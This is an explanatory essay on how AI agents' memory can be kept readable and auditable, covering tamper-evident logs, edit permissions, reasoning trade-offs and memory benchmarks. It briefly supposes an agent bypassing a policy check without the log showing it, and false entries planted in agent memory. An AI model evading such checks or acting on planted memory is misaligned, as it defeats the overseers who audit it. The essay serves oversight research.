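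Context is easy to overlook. In one example, a policy check blocks the first version of an agent's email, a person approves the second, and the agent sends it. If the log contains only the final email, an auditor can't tell whether the agent complied with the check or bypassed it.

Nian and colleagues also prove that if a record omits a field that a policy depends on, nobody can determine from the record whether the agent complied, however many events it contains. Suppose the office has a rule that only the purchasing department may change an approver. If the log records that "Dana" became "Eli" but not who made the change, the auditor can't tell whether the change was legitimate. For a derived note, the required fields should include its justifications.

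Keeping a good record doesn't have to slow the agent down much. Checking actions before they ran and keeping a tamper-evident record of them added a median of 8.3 milliseconds.

### Who may edit the memory

Anyone who can correct an agent's memory can also corrupt it. A person who can replace "Dana" with "Eli" can enter their own name instead, and the agent will follow the false entry just as it would a true one. If the design updates everything derived from a changed entry, the false information spreads there too. Memory that is easy to edit therefore needs limits on who may write what, and a record of who made each change.

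These limits also have to cover the agent's own entries. *Always-On Agents* cites an audit of 2,050 entries in real assistants' memories, 96% of which the system had created without the user asking. If the agent summarises an outsider's email, the summary can lose any sign of its source and look like the agent's own knowledge. Some designs prevent this by attaching the source to each entry and giving derived entries no more authority than their sources had. The office agent could then store a supplier's claim about who approves its invoices, but not act on it until someone in purchasing had confirmed it.

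To protect the record of edits, Nian and colleagues rank logs by how hard they are to alter unnoticed. The weakest have no protection, and append-only logs come next. In a hash-chained log, each entry includes a fingerprint of the one before it:

$$h_i = H(e_i, h_{i-1})$$

Here *e* is an entry, *h* its fingerprint and *H* the function that computes it. Changing the entry for 5 March changes its fingerprint, which no longer matches the one in the next entry. Someone who controls the whole log could recompute every later fingerprint, so the strongest logs also carry digital signatures that an outsider can check.

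A signature shows who made an entry but doesn't prove that the entry is true. If a colleague in purchasing mistakenly confirms Dana as the approver on 8 March, the signed entry will be wrong, but an auditor will know whom to ask. This works only if the people who edit the memory can't use the signing key or alter the log. Otherwise, someone could change the approver and then rewrite the evidence of the change.

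## What readable designs cost and how designs are combined

Logging and signing edits adds little to an agent's running costs. Keeping knowledge in a form people can read could be a bigger drawback if it limits what the agent can store or how fast it can reason. This worry comes partly from a mathematical result about formal languages and partly from a looser idea that neural networks can hold knowledge no sentence could express.

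### Leaving things unsaid

Levesque and Brachman (1985), in *A Fundamental Tradeoff in Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*, argue that the more a language for storing knowledge can express, the harder it is to work out everything that follows from what it stores. By expressive power they mostly mean the ability to leave details unspecified. A simple database table can list Dana as the approver of invoice 140. It cannot record that either Dana or Eli approves it, or that somebody in purchasing does. First-order logic, the standard formal language for reasoning about things and their relations, can express both.

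This limitation makes tables easy to use. A program can find out how many invoices Dana approves by counting rows, assuming the table is complete. But suppose the agent knows only that Dana or Eli approves invoice 140, and that each of them sends the invoices they approve to accounts. To establish that invoice 140 will go to accounts, a program has to consider both cases. With 20 such either-or statements, there can be about a million combinations. In full first-order logic, no program can determine for every statement whether it follows from the stored ones.

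These results concern the worst case, and many questions are easy to answer. Levesque and Brachman thought this offered little reassurance for a robot that has to work out whether it is raining before it can act, because nobody could say what an average question looks like.

Writing the memory in English doesn't avoid the problem, since English can express at least as much as first-order logic. A language model that reads the notes will answer quickly, but with no guarantee that it has found what follows from them. Levesque and Brachman discuss a similar compromise, a theorem prover that stops after a time limit and answers "unknown". They objected that such a prover is guaranteed to answer, but it is hard to specify what the answer will be. A language model is even less predictable, because it may give a wrong answer where the theorem prover would have answered "unknown".

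### One operator too many

The difference between an easy language and a hard one can be small. Brachman and Levesque (1984), in *The Tractability of Subsumption in Frame-Based Description Languages*, define a language called FL for describing types of things. It has four operators:

- AND combines several descriptions.
- (ALL invoice urgent) describes anything whose invoices are all urgent.
- (SOME invoice) describes anything with at least one invoice.
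- (RESTR invoice hardware) narrows the relation "invoice" to invoices for hardware.

A second language, FL⁻, leaves out RESTR. In both languages, description A subsumes description B if anything that fits B must also fit A. For example, "supplier" subsumes "supplier whose invoices are all urgent".

A program can test this quickly in FL⁻. It removes nested ANDs, merges the ALL conditions that concern the same relation, and then looks for a match in B for each part of A. Its running time grows at most with the square of the descriptions' length.

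With RESTR, this matching can miss valid conclusions. Here is a description of a department:

```
(AND (ALL (RESTR supplier (SOME (RESTR invoice hardware)))
          reliable)
     (ALL (RESTR supplier (ALL (RESTR invoice hardware) urgent))
          reliable))
```

The first condition is that every supplier with a hardware invoice is reliable. The second is that every supplier whose hardware invoices are all urgent is reliable. Together they imply that all the department's suppliers are reliable, because a supplier with a hardware invoice falls under the first condition, and a supplier without one falls under the second, since it has no non-urgent hardware invoices. Neither condition is enough alone, so the program has to reason by cases, even though FL has no operator for "or" or "not".

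Brachman and Levesque proved that testing subsumption in FL is hard in general by translating formulas of propositional logic into FL descriptions. One formula implies another exactly when the second formula's description subsumes the first's, so a fast test for subsumption would also be a fast test for logical implication. Computer scientists strongly believe that no fast test for implication can exist.

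Reasoning in FL⁻ stays fast when one adds operators for "at least two" and for chains of relations, which together can describe a person with at least two grandchildren. Nebel (1988) concluded that reasoning is intractable in any system with a non-trivial description language. That conclusion was too pessimistic if it covers small but useful languages such as EL, which has AND and a version of SOME that can also specify the type of the related thing. Brandt shows in *Reasoning in ELH w.r.t. General Concept Inclusion Axioms* that reasoning in EL stays fast even with general statements about which types include which, but that adding "or" makes it hard.

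A designer could allow the office agent to store only simple facts and get complete answers quickly, but "Dana or Eli approves invoice 140" would then have to be stored elsewhere. Doyle and Patil objected to such restrictions because they often leave a language too limited for practical work.

### What can a vector hold that a sentence can't?

The trade-off is about how hard it is to find everything that follows from stored statements, and a network that answers quickly isn't guaranteed to find it all. It doesn't show that neural networks can express more than symbols can.

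Any vector stored on a computer is a finite list of numbers, so it can be written out exactly in a text file. The claim that networks can store more because they need no symbols is therefore literally false for computer memory. But the printed numbers would be useless to a reader, so the important question is how much would be lost by replacing the vector with a description that people understand.

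Some knowledge would lose a lot in a readable design. Chella, Frixione and Lieto (2017), in *Representational Issues in the Debate on the Standard Model of the Mind*, contrast strict definitions with knowledge of what is typical. A whale is a mammal by definition, but it has many traits typical of fish. They recommend conceptual spaces, a framework by Peter Gärdenfors in which each dimension is a quality such as weight or brightness. A thing is a point in the space and a concept is a region. The most typical example lies at the region's centre, and the distance between two points measures how much the things differ.

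The office agent could place each invoice in such a space by its amount, number of items and delivery time. It could then notice an invoice that breaks no rule but lies far from the supplier's usual ones. The note "this supplier's invoices are usually around €2,000" would leave out most of that information.

An overseer could still read this memory, even though it stores numbers, because someone has labelled its dimensions. Learned vectors are harder to read because their dimensions may not match any quality people have a word for. Chella and colleagues suggest using conceptual spaces to interpret the inner layers of neural networks, but they support this with arguments and earlier analyses, not a new experiment.

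Vectors can also be ambiguous about facts that a sentence would state clearly. A point halfway between Dana and Eli might mean that one of them approves the invoice, that both have to sign, or that the approver is a third person who resembles both. A network could learn separate vectors for these, but an overseer couldn't tell them apart by measuring distances. Vectors therefore have an advantage for knowledge made up of many fine gradations, such as what a forged signature looks like, but not for facts such as an approver's name.

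### Same tasks, different stores

Experiments can show whether readable stores make agents less successful. Xiong, Hu and Clune (2026), in *Learning to Continually Learn via Meta-learning Agentic Memory Designs*, tested several of these stores on the same household chores, text adventures, rule-changing puzzles and dungeon games. Each agent filled its memory from one set of tasks, then attempted new tasks without changing that memory. The table shows average success rates.

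| Memory | GPT-5 nano | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.1% | 41.1% |
| Records of past tasks | 8.6% | 48.6% |
| Lessons from each task (ReasoningBank) | 7.5% | 40.1% |
| One running set of notes (Dynamic Cheatsheet) | 7.2% | 46.5% |
| Graph of tasks, key steps and lessons (G-Memory) | 7.7% | 46.0% |
| Designs found by an automated search (ALMA) | 12.3% | 53.9% |

Of the four human-made designs, the plainest did best with both models, but the differences among them were small and the results for single games varied considerably between runs. In the GitOfThoughts tests, too, no kind of store was reliably more accurate than another.

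Having a language model rewrite the records also takes a lot of processing. Cai and colleagues found that to build a memory from a conversation of 100,000 tokens, models had to read about 200,000 tokens for Mem0, 1.3 million for EverMemOS and 2.1 million for A-MEM. When the researchers joined conversations into longer sessions, Mem0 stored fewer entries, lost more of the relevant evidence and answered fewer questions correctly. Their own system, Threader, keeps the original text and scored 3% to 7% higher than the best of seven other systems on two benchmarks. The original text was also easier to audit than the rewritten memories and took less processing to store.

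Latent and parametric stores have been worse at recalling facts. NextMem's model answered far fewer questions from vectors than from the original text, and Zhao and Wu's weight changes made no real difference for single facts.

Results for updated facts are mixed. Zep's graph helped GPT-4o but not GPT-4o mini, and in Zhao and Wu's system, leaving an outdated note's vectors active reduced accuracy. These studies used different models and questions, so they don't provide a ranking of text, graphs, vectors and weights. But they give little reason to think the office agent would remember approvers better with an unreadable memory.

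### What MemAudit could reconstruct

Success rates don't directly show what a memory contains, so *MEMAUDIT* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested how much an outsider could learn about a user from the memory an agent leaves behind.

They created 50 simulated users, each with 31 hidden facts about their skills, knowledge, past experiences, character and preferences for how an assistant should help. For each fact, they wrote an everyday task that might bring it up without naming it. A separate model checked that nobody could guess the fact from the task alone. In one case, a user asks when to pay off a loan early. In later messages, the user insists on keeping an emergency fund and not risking it for a small gain, which reveals a cautious attitude to money.

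After all 31 tasks, one model tried to reconstruct each fact from the agent's memory, and another scored the result from 0 to 1. The first model received either the full store or only the five items that the memory's own search returned.

| Memory | Tasks completed | Score from full store | Score from five items |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.94% | 0 | not tested |
| Every message, word for word | 99.94% | 0.624 | 0.503 |
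| A-MEM | 99.94% | 0.611 | 0.540 |
| Mem0 | 99.87% | 0.613 | 0.473 |
| Mem-T | 99.94% | 0.130 | 0.465 |

Without any memory, the agent completed all but one of the 1,550 tasks. The users gave it what it needed during each conversation, and most conversations lasted only two or three turns, so completing these tasks couldn't show that the agent had remembered anything. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks were easy. Other tasks, such as those in MemoryArena, do depend on memory.

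Mem-T uses a small model trained to manage memory. It wrote roughly 480,000 characters per user, too many to fit in the reading model's context window. Mem-T's score of 0.130 isn't comparable with the other scores, but the size of its store shows that a memory made entirely of readable text can still be too long to read in one go.

The score of 0.624 for complete transcripts is surprisingly low, because that store kept every message. Ma and colleagues classify 481 of its failures as memory failures, meaning that the user had revealed the fact but the reading model couldn't reconstruct it. No message was missing, so these failures must come from the reading model, the scoring or the classification. People checked 30 of the study's supposed memory failures and confirmed in only 22 that the user had revealed the fact. So 0.62 may be close to the most this method can recover. Compared with that,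 A-MEM and Mem0 lost almost nothing, although they stored less than half as much text. Mem0 probably did so well here because the conversations were much shorter than those in which Cai and colleagues saw it lose evidence.

The drop from the full store to five items, which ranges from 0.07 for A-MEM to 0.14 for Mem0, is better evidence of a problem with memory. An overseer who reads the whole store can therefore learn things about a user that the agent's search would miss, and would overestimate what the agent can use.

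Past experiences were the hardest facts to recover, with scores of 0.42 to 0.45 from the full stores, compared with 0.76 to 0.77 for preferences. Users often state a preference in a single message, but an experience counts as recovered only if the memory links the event to its effect on the user. A system can save the event without that link.

Ma and colleagues also tested whether recoverable memories help an agent answer as a particular user would. On a five-point scale, agents with the three memories other than Mem-T scored 4.10 to 4.13, compared with 3.88 without memory. The three memories ranked in the same order as in the five-item scores, but gaps of at most 0.03 are too small to mean much. The study used simulated users and picked facts on which each one had a strong position, so real people would probably be harder to reconstruct.

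### Memory designs chosen by success rate

The best results in the table of success rates came from ALMA, in which a language model invents the memory designs. GPT-5 picks a few earlier designs from an archive, favouring those that worked well and that it hasn't picked often. It reads their code and test logs, writes a new design in Python, fixes errors and adds the result to the archive. Xiong and colleagues ran 11 rounds, which produced 43 designs, and chose the most successful one for each benchmark.

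ALMA's designs suited their tasks, storing room layouts and object positions for household chores and building libraries of strategies for puzzles. On the rule-changing puzzles, the handmade Dynamic Cheatsheet did better with GPT-5 mini, at 38.0% compared with 33.3%, despite the abstract's claim that ALMA's designs beat the handmade ones on every benchmark. The percentages fit a test of 14 puzzles run three times, so the difference would be two successes in 42 attempts.

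Xiong and colleagues restricted the search to text memories, partly because they are easier to interpret, so an overseer can read both the Python code and the text it stores. The search selected only for success, and would have favoured vectors if they had been allowed and had scored higher. It also did not reward recording where an entry came from, because that wouldn't help an agent win a dungeon game.

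Xiong and colleagues ran the generated code in an isolated environment, and people checked it for harmful actions. They want more systematic inspection as such systems grow. A developer could also build inspection into the search, for example by rejecting any design that can't list everything it stores about a named person. Running the search with and without that requirement would show how much it reduces success, which existing comparisons don't measure.

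### Combining readable and unreadable stores

A designer can use different forms for different kinds of knowledge. KRYPTON, a system from the 1980s, responded to the trade-off between expressive power and speed in this way. As Levesque and Brachman describe it, KRYPTON used a restricted language like FL to define terms and full first-order logic to state facts about the world. The office agent could define "hardware invoice" in the restricted language and get fast, complete answers about which invoices are hardware invoices. It would store "Dana or Eli approves invoice 140" in first-order logic, where reasoning might be slow, and people could read both the definition and the fact.

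Other designs combine symbols with numbers. The cognitive architecture ACT-R stores facts as symbols but uses numerical activations to determine which fact the agent retrieves. DUAL PECCS, which Chella and colleagues describe, adds conceptual spaces to a formal vocabulary. It can represent a whale's similarity to fish in the spaces and keep the definition that classifies the whale as a mammal in the vocabulary.

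#### Models that learn to look facts up

Adding a database to an ordinary language model doesn't remove the facts the model has learned. Limited Memory Language Models, which researchers at Cornell University introduced in 2025, address this during pretraining, when a model first learns from large amounts of text. The developers mark facts in the training text and insert a database lookup before each one. The model learns to write the lookup but isn't scored on predicting the value it returns, so training does little to make the model memorise that value.

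If the office agent used such a model, it would request the name of the person who approves the supplier's invoices, and a program would insert "Dana" from the database. On 5 March, an overseer could change the entry to "Eli" with much less risk that the model would use an old answer from its weights instead.

The weights would still hold the model's command of language and determine when it looks something up. They might also hold facts that the developers failed to mark. An overseer can read a lookup once the model has written it, but can't tell in advance which questions will trigger one. Changing the database entry wouldn't correct a separate note about Dana and hardware. A company also can't easily add this property to a model that someone else has already pretrained.

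#### Moving knowledge between text and weights

MemOS combines memory stored as text, cached vectors and weights. Yang and colleagues classify it as a hierarchical memory that converts items between these forms according to a policy. Each item is a "MemCube", which holds the content and details such as its source and version. The system could cache the vectors for a note that the agent uses constantly, or train stable knowledge into a small set of added weights. It could also move outdated knowledge from weights back into text.

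This reduces repeated reading, but it creates more copies to correct. Suppose MemOS had trained the fact about Dana into weights in February. Editing the text on 5 March would leave the trained version in place unless the system also retired it. The version information could help a program find the trained version, but it would not show every effect the training had on the weights. It would be safer to treat the text as the master copy and rebuild the vectors and weights from it after each change.

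| Combination | What people can read | What stays unreadable |
|---|---|---|
| KRYPTON | Definitions and facts | Nothing, though a chain of reasoning may be very long |
| Language agent with separate text stores | Records, notes and program code | The model's weights, which determine how it uses them |
| Limited Memory Language Model | Facts in the database | When the model looks something up, and any facts it learned anyway |
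| MemOS | Text, sources and versions | Cached vectors and trained weights |

### Is readable memory worth the cost?

The case against insisting on readable memory rests mainly on computing costs. Yang and colleagues describe the cost of running an agent roughly as follows:

$$\text{Cost} \approx \alpha N + C_{\text{tools}} + C_{\text{memory}} + C_{\text{retries}}$$

Here *N* is the number of tokens the model generates and α is the cost of each. Rereading text notes at every step raises the third term, which could add a large cost for an agent that takes thousands of steps a day. But a memory that prevents mistakes lowers the last term, so a more expensive memory can still make the agent cheaper to run.

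Critics can also argue that readable memory offers less control than it seems to. XCON's rules were readable but became hard to maintain, and a language model may fail to use a note that an overseer has corrected. Readable memory also exposes personal information, because anyone who opens the file can read what the agent has stored about Dana. Storing that information as vectors would make casual snooping harder.

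Unreadable memory has the same problems as readable memory and gives an overseer fewer ways to find them, which weakens the argument about control. In the WebShop experiment, researchers could find the harmful workflow by reading the memory and then delete it. If the same advice had been spread across a network's weights, they would have had to suspect it first and then design a test for it. Access controls and deletion protect privacy better than unreadable storage does, since someone can often recover information from vectors by training a decoder or questioning the model.

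If latent memories come to outperform text, a company that keeps its agent's memory readable will have an agent that succeeds less often and uses more computing time, and competitors may avoid that disadvantage. So far, the tests show little loss of success when facts and events are stored as text. The office agent could keep approvers, spending limits and past decisions as text, and use vectors to recognise suspicious signatures. A person should make the final decision on any invoice flagged this way, because the agent can't explain in words what looked wrong.
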